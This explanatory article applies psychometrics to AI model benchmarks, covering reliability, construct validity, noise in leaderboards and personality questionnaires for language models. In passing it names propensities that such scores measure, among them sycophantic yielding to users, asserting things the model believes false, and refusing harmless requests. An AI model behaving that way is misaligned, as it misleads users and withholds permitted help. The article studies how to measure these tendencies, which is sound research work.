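# How to tell whether a new AI model metric measures something real or only noise

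## What a metric must show: repeatable scores and a real construct

Researchers evaluate large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by giving them sets of tasks and scoring their answers. Many scores measure ability, such as the share of mathematics problems a model solves. Others concern propensities, or what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Examples include how often it gives way to a user's mistaken opinion, how often it asserts things it has reason to think false, and how closely its choices fit a list of values. These scores have names like sycophancy rate, honesty score and alignment index, and new ones appear frequently.

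Suppose a paper announces such a score and ranks thirty models on it. The ranking may be mostly noise, in which case a second run would reshuffle it. It may be stable but put the models in roughly the order that any test of general ability would, in which case the score is a new name for an old quantity. Or the score may capture a lasting difference between models that no existing test picks up. The paper's title and its bar chart of the results can look the same in all three cases.

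Psychologists have faced this problem for more than a century, and most of the tools for it come from psychometrics, their science of measurement. A benchmark is a set of tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. A construct is the property the score is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the benchmark GSM8K as an example. GSM8K's items are grade-school word problems, the rule is an exact match with the right answer, and the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Even here, what the score measures can differ from the construct, because a model also needs reading comprehension and arithmetic to get an item right, and the gap is much wider for a construct like honesty.

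### Reliability

Classical test theory starts from a single equation:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average a model would get if someone repeated the test endlessly, varying everything that shouldn't matter. The error is the difference between one particular result and that average. A true score can still misrepresent the construct. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, gives the example of a thermometer that is perfectly consistent but wrong because it always reads two degrees too high.

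Across a group of models, scores vary partly because the models differ and partly because of error. If the errors have nothing to do with the true scores, the two variances simply add, and reliability is the models' share of the total:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of error)

It runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise).

Suppose a group of models has true scores on a 200-item test that average 70% correct, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If each item counts as an independent draw, the error has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 points. The variances are 16 for the true scores and 10.5 for the error, so the reliability is 16 / (16 + 10.5), or about 0.60. The test would rank two models whose true scores are 4 points apart in the wrong order about one time in five.

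With 800 items the error falls to 1.6 points and the reliability rises to 16 / 18.6, or 0.86. The Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of a test K times as long, provides a check:

new reliability = K × old reliability / (1 + (K − 1) × old reliability)

For K = 4 and an old reliability of 0.60, the formula gives 2.4 / 2.8, again 0.86. It assumes that the added items are as good as the old ones. It also explains how a benchmark can be reliable when its individual items are not. In one of the Stanford chapter's simulations, a single graded answer has a reliability of only about 0.09, but a hundred such answers together have a reliability of about 0.91.

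Reliability depends on both the test and the group of models taking it. On the same 200 items, reliability is 0.28 for closely matched models whose true scores have a spread of only 2 points, and 0.90 for a mixed group with a spread of 10 points. Including a few very weak models can therefore produce an impressive figure. Once the best models pass nearly every item on an aging benchmark, the test can no longer tell them apart, but an overall reliability figure hides this because the weaker models' scores are still spread out.

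### What counts as a retest

Researchers need some form of repetition to estimate reliability. To measure test-retest reliability in people, they usually give the same questionnaire again a few weeks later. For a language model, repeating the test can mean several things.

The easiest way to check whether a score repeats is to draw new answers to the same prompts. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero, the randomness nearly disappears and the two runs agree almost perfectly. That agreement is little evidence that the metric is reliable, because every other source of error is still there.

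Rewording the prompts is a harder test. Switching from multiple choice to open answers, or reordering the worked examples in a prompt, can change which of two models scores higher. In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) write that paraphrases may scatter the scores at random, which is a reliability problem. A prompt that gives the model a persona may instead shift its scores consistently in one direction. This suggests that the prompt has introduced a second, unintended construct, which is a validity problem. They add that it was uncertain which prompts would have which effect.

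A researcher can also write new items of the same kind, since any 200 items are only a sample from a much larger stock of possible ones. Or another judge can grade the same answers. This matters a great deal for safety-related scores, where the grader is often an LLM judge, a language model that marks the answers of other models. Raw agreement between two judges flatters them when one verdict is common, so the usual statistic, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

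kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges each call 80% of answers honest, they would agree on 68% by chance, so 84% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.5.

Finally, a researcher can test a later version of the model. This is the most ambiguous kind of retest, because a changed score may reflect error or a real change in the model. Wang and colleagues ask whether a fine-tuned model (one given further training) is still the "same person", and leave the question open.

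These repetitions don't substitute for one another. When several judges grade several items, the error in a model's standing relative to the others has three parts:

error variance = (model-by-item variance / number of items) + (model-by-judge variance / number of judges) + (remaining variance / (items × judges))

The model-by-judge variance reflects judges who favour particular models. Only more judges will reduce it, no matter how many items are added. So a "test-retest reliability of 0.95" is hard to interpret without knowing what varied between the tests.

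There are ways to estimate reliability from a single run. One is to split the test into two halves, correlate the half-scores across models and step the result up to full length with Spearman-Brown. Cronbach's alpha does this in effect for every possible split at once. For a test of M items,

alpha = M / (M − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Alpha measures internal consistency, or how strongly scores on different items correlate, but people often overinterpret it. A thousand copies of one easy question would have very high internal consistency and almost no value. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter warns that a benchmark with an alpha of 0.95 might be reliably measuring which models had seen the questions in training.

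Reliability coefficients don't detect errors that repeat. A judge biased toward the first or the longer answer will show the same bias when the test is repeated, and two judges that share the bias can agree closely. Swapping the order of the answers exposes a bias toward the first position, because the judge then picks the other answer, but a researcher has to think of the bias before designing the check.

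### How noise can pass for novelty

Low reliability does more damage than blurring a ranking. It also makes a metric look original.

To show that a new score isn't general ability under another name, authors often correlate it with a capability score across models and point to a low number. But error in either score drags the correlation towards zero. Charles Spearman showed in 1904 how to correct for this, as Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, recounts. If the errors in the two scores are independent,

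observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

A metric that measures only capability has a true correlation of 1 with a capability score. If the capability score has a reliability of 0.95 and the new metric has a reliability of 0.15 (about that of a 23-item test in the illustrative example above), the observed correlation is √(0.15 × 0.95), about 0.38.

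A correlation of 0.38 corresponds to 14% shared variance. An author could conclude that the new score is largely independent of capability when it is really an unreliable test of capability. If the new metric's reliability were 0.90, the same 0.38 would mean a true correlation of about 0.41, and something other than capability would account for much of the stable variation in scores. The correlation alone can't distinguish these cases, so the reliability check has to come first.

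In principle, dividing by the square root recovers the true correlation. But the correction is imprecise when reliabilities are low, because it magnifies small errors in estimating them, and the observed correlation is itself uncertain. With thirty models, a 95% interval around 0.38 runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.65. The correction also assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If the same judge grades both tests, its quirks can make the errors correlated, which pushes the observed correlation up.

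### Construct validity

Even if a score is repeatable, we still need to know what it measures. An employer can compare a typing test with actual typing, but nobody has an equivalent standard for anxiety or honesty. For such cases, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed validating a test the way scientists test a theory. A construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network" of laws that tie it to other constructs and, at some points, to things people can observe. Anyone who claims that a test measures the construct is predicting how its scores will behave across that network. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of the construct.

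Cronbach and Meehl's running example is a hypothetical test X, which correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. If the only aim is to predict sweating, that correlation is enough. But if someone proposes that X measures proneness to anxiety, another explanation is that X might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students take failure badly. So Cronbach and Meehl add that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and negligibly with social class, vocational aim and value-orientation. The negligible correlations matter as much as the high ones because they make the ambition explanation hard to defend.

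A known-groups test is one of several kinds of evidence that can enter such a network. A researcher takes groups that should differ on the construct and checks whether their scores differ. Thurstone and Chave did this for a scale of attitudes toward the Church by comparing church members with people who did not attend. Finding no difference would have seriously undermined the scale. A perfect separation would also have been suspicious, since the scale was meant to measure attitude rather than attendance. Language models suit this design rather well because a researcher can create the groups, for instance by training one copy of a model to flatter users and leaving another copy alone.

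A metric has predictive validity if its scores forecast behaviour outside the test. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, college students who scored high for engineering on a vocational interest questionnaire were mostly in engineering careers 19 years later. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest checking whether chatbots that score higher for emotional understanding get better reviews from users. Predictive validity is arguably the most important evidence for a safety score, because people who rely on the score care about what a model does once it is in use.

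Interventions offer another kind of evidence. A test remains a fair measure of intellectual functioning if coaching that raises pupils' scores also improves their schoolwork, but not if it raises only the scores.

A measure that indicates an ability in humans may not indicate the same ability in AI models. Wang and colleagues give the example of processing speed, which psychologists treat as an indicator of intelligence in people. Small language models usually run faster than large ones, but no one concludes that they are more intelligent.

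A researcher need not drop a new score because it disagrees with an older standard, such as human ratings. Cronbach and Meehl recall that people first judged temperature by touch, and accepted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with what they felt. People came to trust the thermometer over touch because it was more consistent and fitted physical theory much better, but only after a long series of successful predictions. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, in the theory of the construct or in the experiment. An author who blames the theory has to collect fresh data for the revised one, and Cronbach and Meehl hold that nobody should base a final decision on the test until then.

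This evidence doesn't give a single validity coefficient, but it sometimes gives bounds. If researchers define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with an arithmetic test, then at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the creativity test's reliable variance is something other than creativity. If the same test correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that does require creativity, a tentative lower bound for creativity's share is 36%. That share then lies between 36% and 84%, a wide range but more informative than declaring the test valid. More data of the same kind won't always narrow the range, because quite different underlying structures can produce identical responses, as Truong and Koyejo observe in *AI Measurement Science*.

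### Same trait, different method

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Campbell and Fiske turned part of this programme into a procedure. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and tabulate all the correlations. Different tests of the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and tests of different traits should not agree too much (discriminant validity). Discriminant validity was the less familiar requirement. Campbell and Fiske argued that a test can fail because it correlates too highly with tests it was meant to differ from.

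Researchers vary the method because every test score reflects both a trait and the procedure used to measure it. Two scores may agree because they measure the same trait, or because they share a rater, format or answer sheet. Agreement that comes from a shared procedure is called method variance. With language models, it can come from a shared judge or prompt generator. If one LLM judge grades both "honesty" and "helpfulness" and gives higher scores to long, confident answers, the two scores will correlate even if honesty and helpfulness are unrelated in the models being tested.

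One of Campbell and Fiske's examples uses data that Kelley and Krey published in 1934. Schoolchildren rated their classmates on courtesy, honesty and other traits, and took a word-association test that scored the same traits. Peer ratings of honesty correlated 0.74 with peer ratings of courtesy, but 0.12 with honesty scores on the word-association test, slightly less than with courtesy scores on that test (0.14). The children seem to have been rating something like general likeability.

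Noise explains some of the low correlation of 0.12 between the two honesty measures, but clearly not most of it. The association test's reliability for honesty was only 0.38, against 0.80 for the peer ratings. Correcting for attenuation raises the correlation between the two measures to about 0.22. The same correction raises the correlation between peer-rated honesty and peer-rated courtesy to about 0.91.

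Campbell and Fiske ask for four things from such a table:

- Two methods of measuring one trait should correlate clearly above zero.
- That correlation should exceed those between different traits measured by different methods.
- It should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
- The pattern of relations among the traits should look alike whichever methods are in use.

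Most of the data sets they collected fell short. One of the better ones came from a study of 124 trainee clinical psychologists, who rated themselves and their teammates on 22 traits. Self-ratings and teammates' ratings correlated 0.46 for assertiveness, which is respectable for two separate points of view. The correlation was 0.14 for "unshakable poise" and −0.07 for self-centredness.

Psychologists call it the jangle fallacy when someone treats one thing as two because it has two names. Campbell and Fiske's classic example is a social intelligence test that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Its memory, comprehension and vocabulary parts correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another. Each part correlated more strongly, at 0.31 to 0.48, with the part of an ordinary mental alertness test that used the same kind of task. The data therefore gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate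 trait. Likewise, if a new safety score ranks models just as capability benchmarks do, the ranking is no evidence that the score measures something separate from capability.

The reverse mistake, the jingle fallacy, is to treat two things as one because they share a name. Two tests labeled "sycophancy" may hardly correlate. Campbell and Fiske list the possible explanations for such a result: neither test measures the trait, only one does, or the supposed trait is really a set of separate responses to different situations.

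Researchers can make a minimal case for convergence by showing that two clearly different methods agree. They can always test discrimination further, because they can show only that a measure differs from the alternatives they compared it with. For example, ruling out general capability doesn't rule out answer length or a readiness to refuse requests.

### Finding shared dimensions in a table of scores

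A researcher can read the correlations among three or four tests by eye, but with thirty tests it helps to have a summary. The most common method is principal component analysis (PCA), which first finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. It then repeatedly finds the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier ones, until it has accounted for all the variation.

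In an invented example, thirty models take a mathematics test, a coding test and a new test of "candour". Mathematics and coding scores have a correlation of 0.80, and candour scores have a correlation of 0.10 with each. PCA usually begins by rescaling the scores on each test to a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 3.

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
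| Variance, out of 3 | 1.82 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Loading of mathematics | 0.94 | −0.12 | 0.32 |
| Loading of coding | 0.94 | −0.12 | −0.32 |
| Loading of candour | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Average variance in random data | about 1.3 | about 1.0 | about 0.7 |

A loading is the correlation between a test and a component. Component 1 is close to the average of the mathematics and coding scores, and it accounts for 61% of the total variance. Component 2 is almost entirely the candour test. Component 3 is the difference between a model's mathematics and coding scores.

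PCA always produces components, even from random numbers, and in a small sample the largest can look substantial. Parallel analysis guards against this by running PCA on many random data sets of the same shape (here thirty models by three tests) and keeping a component of the real data only if it is larger than its random counterpart. The bottom row of the table gives the random values. Component 1 is well above its random value (1.82 against 1.3), but component 2 does not exceed its own.

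Parallel analysis rejects a second shared dimension in the data, but a single candour test couldn't have produced one, because a shared dimension needs at least two related tests. The result therefore doesn't show that candour is noise or that it is really capability. Candour's loading of 0.23 on component 1 is evidence against the capability reading, provided the candour test is reliable. The remedy is to add a second candour test that uses a different method. If the two tests correlated 0.70, and the second were as weakly related to mathematics and coding as the first, the eigenvalue of component 2 would rise to about 1.5, above the random threshold.

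Factor analysis is closely related to PCA. It treats each score as a loading times a hidden factor, plus noise specific to that test, and is meant to separate what the tests share from what they don't. Researchers use both methods to study the general capability factor, the single dimension that accounts for much of the variation between models across capability benchmarks.

Neither technique identifies what a dimension is. Campbell and Fiske discuss a data set in which people answered questions about mechanical and electrical facts, in both verbal and pictorial form. The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that a general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variance. That factor might have been practical competence, but it could equally have been skill with multiple-choice tests or conscientiousness about taking tests, since every part of the data depended on those too. Campbell and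 Fiske judged the factor uninterpretable without more varied methods and traits.

### How often authors supply such evidence

Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

Bean and colleagues searched the proceedings of six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024 and had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. A second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, and the chance-corrected agreement between reviewers averaged 0.52. That agreement is moderate, so the percentages below are approximate. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without publishing them at a conference.

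Most of the papers, 78.2%, defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested and said this was often a problem for alignment benchmarks, such as those measuring "harmlessness". Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of papers, but the bar was low, since authors only had to argue that their tasks resembled real work or captured what users want. Only 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for similar phenomena, which is the minimum needed to argue for convergent or discriminant validity. Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests were used to compare results in 16.0% of papers, so about five in six had no statistical check that their ranking of models was more than noise.

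## How much of a leaderboard ranking is noise

The amount of noise in a ranking depends on what a researcher allows to vary: when training stops, the choice of benchmark, or the wording of the questions.

### Noise within a single training run

Developers often test a choice, such as which text to train on, with small models before they pay for a large one. This works only if the benchmark would rank the large models in the same order as the small ones. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a cheap way to tell which benchmarks can support such decisions. They evaluated 465 models (the abstract says 375) on 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The models had between 60 million and 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

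Their measure of noise uses checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Near the end of a run a model's overall quality hardly changes, but its benchmark scores still wobble. Over the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points. The definitions are:

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few checkpoint scores / mean of those scores

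signal = (highest model's score − lowest model's score) / mean score of all the models

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

The models used to measure the signal should have been trained with similar amounts of computation. Dividing by the mean makes benchmarks with different units comparable.

A more obvious retest would be to train the same model again from a different random start, but that requires a full training run each time. Heineman and colleagues did this as a check, training ten models that differed only in their random start and ten that differed only in the order of the training data. Benchmarks with noisier checkpoints also gave noisier results across the retrained models. Checkpoint noise accounted for 82% of the variation between benchmarks in random-start noise (R² = 0.82) and 86% of the variation in data-order noise (R² = 0.86). It therefore seems a reasonable stand-in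 for retraining noise, at least for models of that size.

Here are four of the ratios for models with about 1.5 billion parameters. The noise estimate comes from 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the signal estimate comes from at least eight open models trained with similar amounts of computation.

| Benchmark | Signal | Noise | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
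| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 0.180 | 0.005 | 39.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.139 | 0.010 | 14.5 |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 0.587 | 0.153 | 3.8 |
| MBPP (short programming problems) | 0.221 | 0.251 | 0.9 |

On GSM8K, the gap between the best and worst models was 58.7% of the average score, more than three times the gap on HellaSwag. But OLMo 2's own GSM8K score had a standard deviation of 15.3% of its mean, so the ratio is 0.587 / 0.153, or 3.8. In a bar chart GSM8K would look like the better test for telling models apart, although by this measure HellaSwag is about ten times better. (Its ratio comes from unrounded figures.)

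A ratio of 3.8 is weaker evidence of real differences than it seems, because the signal is a range, and noise alone makes a range greater than zero. If noise is normally distributed, the scores of eight equally good models will span about 2.8 standard deviations on average, and those of 25 will span about 3.9. The two means in the ratio can also differ. A model that solves few problems has a small mean, which inflates its relative noise and probably explains why MBPP's ratio is below 1.

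### Do small models predict the ranking of large ones?

Heineman and colleagues tested the ratio using models of several sizes trained on 25 different collections of text. They defined decision accuracy as the share of pairs of collections that a benchmark ranks the same way with small models (60 to 750 million parameters) as with 1-billion-parameter models. Guessing would give a decision accuracy of 50%.

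Benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio had higher decision accuracy, with an R² of 0.63. Signal and noise each predicted decision accuracy poorly on their own. For example, CommonsenseQA and MMLU had almost the same signal at one scale (0.056 and 0.054), but CommonsenseQA had more than twice the noise. Its decision accuracy was lower and varied more with the choice of late checkpoints.

The 0.63 is probably somewhat too high. Heineman and colleagues chose their measure of signal because it predicted decision accuracy best, and an appendix that compares 22 measures gives 0.57 for the same one. The choice doesn't matter much, though, since an ordinary standard deviation predicts it about equally well. The ratio explains somewhat more than half of the differences in decision accuracy between benchmarks, so it is useful for screening them but can't replace checking a ranking directly.

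At small scale, some benchmarks predicted the larger models' ranking no better than chance. With models of 150 million parameters, GSM8K accuracy matched that ranking for only 46% of pairs.

### Repairs that raise the ratio

The biggest gains came from changing how answers were scored. Small models fail nearly every hard mathematics or coding problem, so their accuracy stays close to zero even while they improve. Heineman and colleagues instead measured bits-per-byte, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. This raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP. Decision accuracy rose from 46.0% to 76.7% on GSM8K and from 68.3% to 95.3% on MBPP. Across all benchmarks, decision accuracy improved on 90%.

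Decision accuracy compares a measure with itself at two model sizes, so these gains show only that bits-per-byte rankings carry over from small models to large ones, not that the model with the better bits-per-byte score will solve more problems. Switching to bits-per-byte makes the score more reliable but also changes what it measures, so anyone who adopts it has to check separately whether it still tracks what the benchmark was meant to measure.

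Averaging the scores of a model's last few checkpoints, which doesn't change what a benchmark measures, helped less. For the average of all 30 benchmarks, decision accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. On 20 of the 30 benchmarks, averaging also reduced the error in predicting a 13-billion-parameter model's score from smaller models.

Dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark can also help. The 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios gave a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than all 57 subjects. For AutoBencher, a set of about 30,000 questions written by a language model, using only the best six topics raised decision accuracy by 5 points. Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may indicate poor questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of questions contain errors, ten were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But chance alone would produce an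 overlap of about seven, so this is weak evidence.

A longer test doesn't always improve reliability as much as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. For example, 300 questions from ARC Easy had less checkpoint noise than all of AutoBencher. One likely reason is that a small change in a model's weights can shift its answers to many similar questions at once, and these shared errors don't average out.

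The ratio accounts only for noise from training, not for noise from prompt wording or judges. Outsiders can't compute it for a commercial model whose developer keeps the checkpoints private. A high ratio also isn't evidence that a benchmark is valid. Every benchmark in the study tests capability, so the figures can't be applied to a sycophancy or honesty score, where an LLM judge may add its own noise.

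### Splitting the variance into named sources

A public leaderboard raises a different problem, because its models come from hundreds of people who built them in different ways. Generalizability theory is a method for finding where the differences in scores come from. It gives a separate variance to each thing that could have been different, such as the items, the judges or the day, and to each combination of them, whereas classical test theory has a single error term. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a test as a sample from a universe of tests a researcher could have used. A score is dependable if it generalizes to that universe.

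A generalizability study (G-study) estimates the variances from data, and a decision study (D-study) then uses them to predict how reliable a planned test would be with, say, twice as many judges. Which variances count as error depends on the claim. If a model does unusually well on one benchmark compared with its general ability, that advantage is error in a claim about general ability but part of the signal in a ranking on that benchmark alone.

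Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by the company Hugging Face. Their data cover 4,287 models submitted by March 2025 and six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (knowledge), GPQA (graduate-level science), MATH Level 5 (mathematics), BBH and MuSR (reasoning) and IFEval (following instructions). They labelled each score by benchmark, architecture (the base model family and generation), contributor (mainly the account that submitted the model) and deployment type (how its makers tuned and packaged it).

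| Source of variance | Share of total |
| --- | --- |
| Benchmark | 43.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% |
| Architecture | 4.2% |
| Deployment type | 1.9% |
| Combinations of contributor, architecture and deployment | 12.5% |
| Combinations that involve the benchmark | 14.8% |
| Everything else | 15.0% |

The 43.1% attributed to the benchmark reflects only that some benchmarks are harder than others, which doesn't affect a ranking because every model is tested on the same six. The benchmark combinations do affect the ranking, because they mean a model's position changes from one benchmark to another.

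These shares allow a rough D-study. The stable differences between models add up to 8.6 + 4.2 + 1.9 + 12.5 = 27.2. If the claim is about general ability, the error for a single benchmark is 14.8 + 15.0 = 29.8, which gives a reliability of 27.2 / 57.0, or 0.48. Averaging six benchmarks divides the error by six, and the reliability rises to 27.2 / 32.2, or about 0.85. So roughly 15% of the variance in the leaderboard's average score would be noise in this sense, compared with about half for a single benchmark.

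The 15% is approximate. Some of "everything else" must be real differences between models that share all their labels, which would make the average more reliable than the 15% implies. But each model was run on each benchmark only once, so a formatting problem that lowered a model's scores on all six would look like a stable lack of ability.

Contributor labels accounted for more variance than architecture and deployment type combined. This order held when Hardy and colleagues made the categories finer or coarser, although the uncertainty ranges for contributor (4% to 13%) and architecture (2% to 9%) overlap. A contributor's account name is presumably a proxy for things the leaderboard doesn't record, such as training data, tuning methods and computing budget. Differences between contributors make it harder to tell which architecture is best, but they are real differences to someone choosing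 a model. The data are observational, so they can't show that a given contributor's methods caused the higher scores.

Hardy and colleagues also re-ranked the models by an estimate of general ability that accounts for model size, deployment type and contributor. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the old one, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But of the roughly 43 models in the top 1%, only one stayed there. Hardy and colleagues conclude that the top places are especially sensitive to noise.

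Random noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the two rankings differed only by random scatter, a correlation of 0.86 would leave about 40% of the top 1% still in the top 1%. The new score also measures something slightly different, since it leaves out skills specific to one benchmark and probably pulls each model's score towards what its size and type predict. The safer conclusion is that the top of the leaderboard depends heavily on how one combines the scores.

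### Why the effect of size looks unstable

Larger models tend to score higher. When Hardy and colleagues added the logarithm of the number of parameters to their analysis, terms involving size accounted for about 40% of the variance, but that figure includes differences in how much size helps from one setting to another. The average effect of size alone accounts for 13.5%, or 26% after removing differences in benchmark difficulty.

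To judge whether one slope can describe the whole leaderboard, they compared the average slope with its variation across benchmarks, contributors, architectures and deployment types:

slope reliability = (average slope)² / ((average slope)² + variance of the slopes)

The result for raw scores was 0.53, which means the standard deviation of the slopes was 94% of the average slope. If the slopes are roughly normal, larger models would score lower than smaller ones in about one setting in seven. Benchmarks were the largest source of this variation, at 30%, followed by contributors at 17%.

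They then fitted a model in which a correct answer depends on a general factor, shared by all six benchmarks, and a factor specific to the item's own benchmark. The general factor rose steeply with size, at a slope of 1.05. The specific factor for MMLU-Pro had a slope of 0.52, and the other five specific factors had slopes between −0.08 and 0.13. A raw score mixes the general and specific factors in proportions that vary by benchmark, so its slope varies too. Once the model separates them, the general factor's slope is very stable, with a reliability of 0.97.

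The reliability figures of 0.53 and 0.97 for the same slope are not directly interchangeable, as Hardy and colleagues note. The lower figure counts every difference between benchmarks and other settings as instability, while the higher one mostly reflects how little the slope changed when they repeated the analysis with different random samples of items. It would therefore be wrong to say that removing noise raised the slope's reliability from 0.53 to 0.97.

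### Dependent items and related models

Most formulas for reliability and error assume that items are independent once we know a model's ability. Among equally able models, those that get question 12 right should be no more likely than the others to get question 40 right. Hardy and colleagues tested six theories of how the leaderboard's items relate to one another, from a single general ability to a general factor plus correlated specific ones. Under all six, some pairs of items were more closely related than the theory could explain.

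Items can have leftover correlation because they share a procedure, such as a required answer format. If some models can't produce that format, they will fail many items together, whatever those items are about. A long test then contains less information than its length suggests. For example, if 200 items have an average leftover correlation of just 0.01, their mean is only as precise as the mean of about 67 independent items (200 / (1 + 199 × 0.01)).

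The models aren't independent either. Many are fine-tuned copies of a few base models, merges of several models, or compressed versions of other models. The 4,287 entries come from 119 combinations of architecture and generation, an average of about 36 each. Treating every entry as separate evidence is pseudo-replication, like surveying 36 members of each family and treating them as a random sample of the population.

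This matters for anyone who wants to show that a new metric is distinct from capability. Suppose that, on both the new metric and a capability score, entries with the same base model have a correlation of 0.7 with one another. For estimating the correlation between the two scores, the 4,287 entries would then be equivalent to about 4,287 / (1 + 35 × 0.7²), or roughly 236, independent models. The 95% margin of error would grow from about 0.03 to about 0.13, so an observed correlation of 0.10 would no longer be distinguishable from zero.

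Hardy and colleagues deal with the problem by including contributors in their statistical model. A simpler remedy is to compute the interval by resampling whole model families instead of individual models. Neither method corrects for models missing from the leaderboard. The leaderboard contained open models that people chose to submit, so its variance shares may not apply to commercial systems. It also had no safety benchmarks or LLM judges, and the shares could differ with other benchmarks or at a later date.

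### Intervals that allow for rewording

The usual confidence interval for a benchmark score reflects only the number of questions. For a model that gets 70% of 500 questions right, it is about ±4 percentage points. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) argues that this interval leaves out an error that more questions won't fix. The questions in a benchmark tend to be phrased in a similar way. If that phrasing happens to suit one model, the benefit repeats across the whole test and doesn't average out.

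One study tested seven small open models on eight tasks and compared each model's score on the original questions with its average over many rewordings. In 38 of the 56 comparisons, the original score was systematically too high or too low, by as much as 15 points. Some models scored too high and others too low, so the errors could change the ranking. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini were steadier, but their scores on the original questions were still off by up to 8 points.

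Their remedy is a clustered bootstrap. It averages a model's results over the rewordings of each question, then draws random samples of questions, with replacement, and recalculates the score each time. The spread of these scores gives the confidence interval. Because the rewordings of a question stay together, 20 versions of it don't count as 20 separate questions. A five-point lead on the original wording isn't good evidence that one model is better until this procedure shows that the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The method assumes that the rewordings are a fair sample of how people would naturally ask the question. Models that are less sensitive to wording need fewer rewordings.

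Jo and Wilson also propose an adaptive test, which repeatedly chooses the questions most informative about a model's ability. It used only 4% to 27% of the questions to reach similar precision, and it separated some models that the bootstrap could not. But it needs good estimates of each question's difficulty beforehand, and it assumes answers are independent given ability. If questions share the kind of leftover correlation that Hardy and colleagues found, the test's intervals will be too narrow, and some of the differences it found between models may not be real.

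## Personality questionnaires for models: repeatable answers that may not predict behaviour

Personality questionnaires rely entirely on self-description, whereas a mathematics benchmark requires a model to solve problems. They ask respondents how strongly they agree with statements such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious". Researchers have given many of these questionnaires to language models, and the answers are often highly repeatable, so they are a good way to test whether a reliable score can still fail to measure what its name suggests.

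In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues compared models' answers to human personality questionnaires with their behaviour in other tasks. For each trait, they calculated how often it was related to behaviour in the direction expected from research on people. The figure ranged from 45% for neuroticism to 62% for agreeableness, where chance would give 50%. Perhaps a model's self-description reveals little about its behaviour, or perhaps traits devised for people, such as neuroticism, are the wrong ones for describing how models differ.

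### A questionnaire written for language models

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tried to separate these explanations with statements about how chatbots behave rather than about feelings. The statements avoid words like "always", which tend to draw the same answer from every model. The questionnaire started with 12 candidate traits, including agreeing too readily with users, refusing harmless requests and adding detail nobody asked for. Each trait had 20 statements, which models rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and five scenarios with four possible responses each. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered all 300 items 30 times, with a new conversation for each answer.

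Contreras ran a factor analysis on the 240 statements, using the first 15 runs. Parallel analysis pointed to 19 factors, but Contreras judged most of them to be small by-products of the method and settled on five after comparing solutions with five to nine. A statement stayed in the questionnaire if it had a loading of at least 0.40 on one factor and less than 0.30 on the others. That left 100 statements on five scales:

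- Responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request.
- Deference: staying within the request and withholding judgement.
- Guardedness: caution and a readiness to refuse ambiguous requests.
- Boldness: original, confident and opinionated answers.
- Verbosity: disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help.

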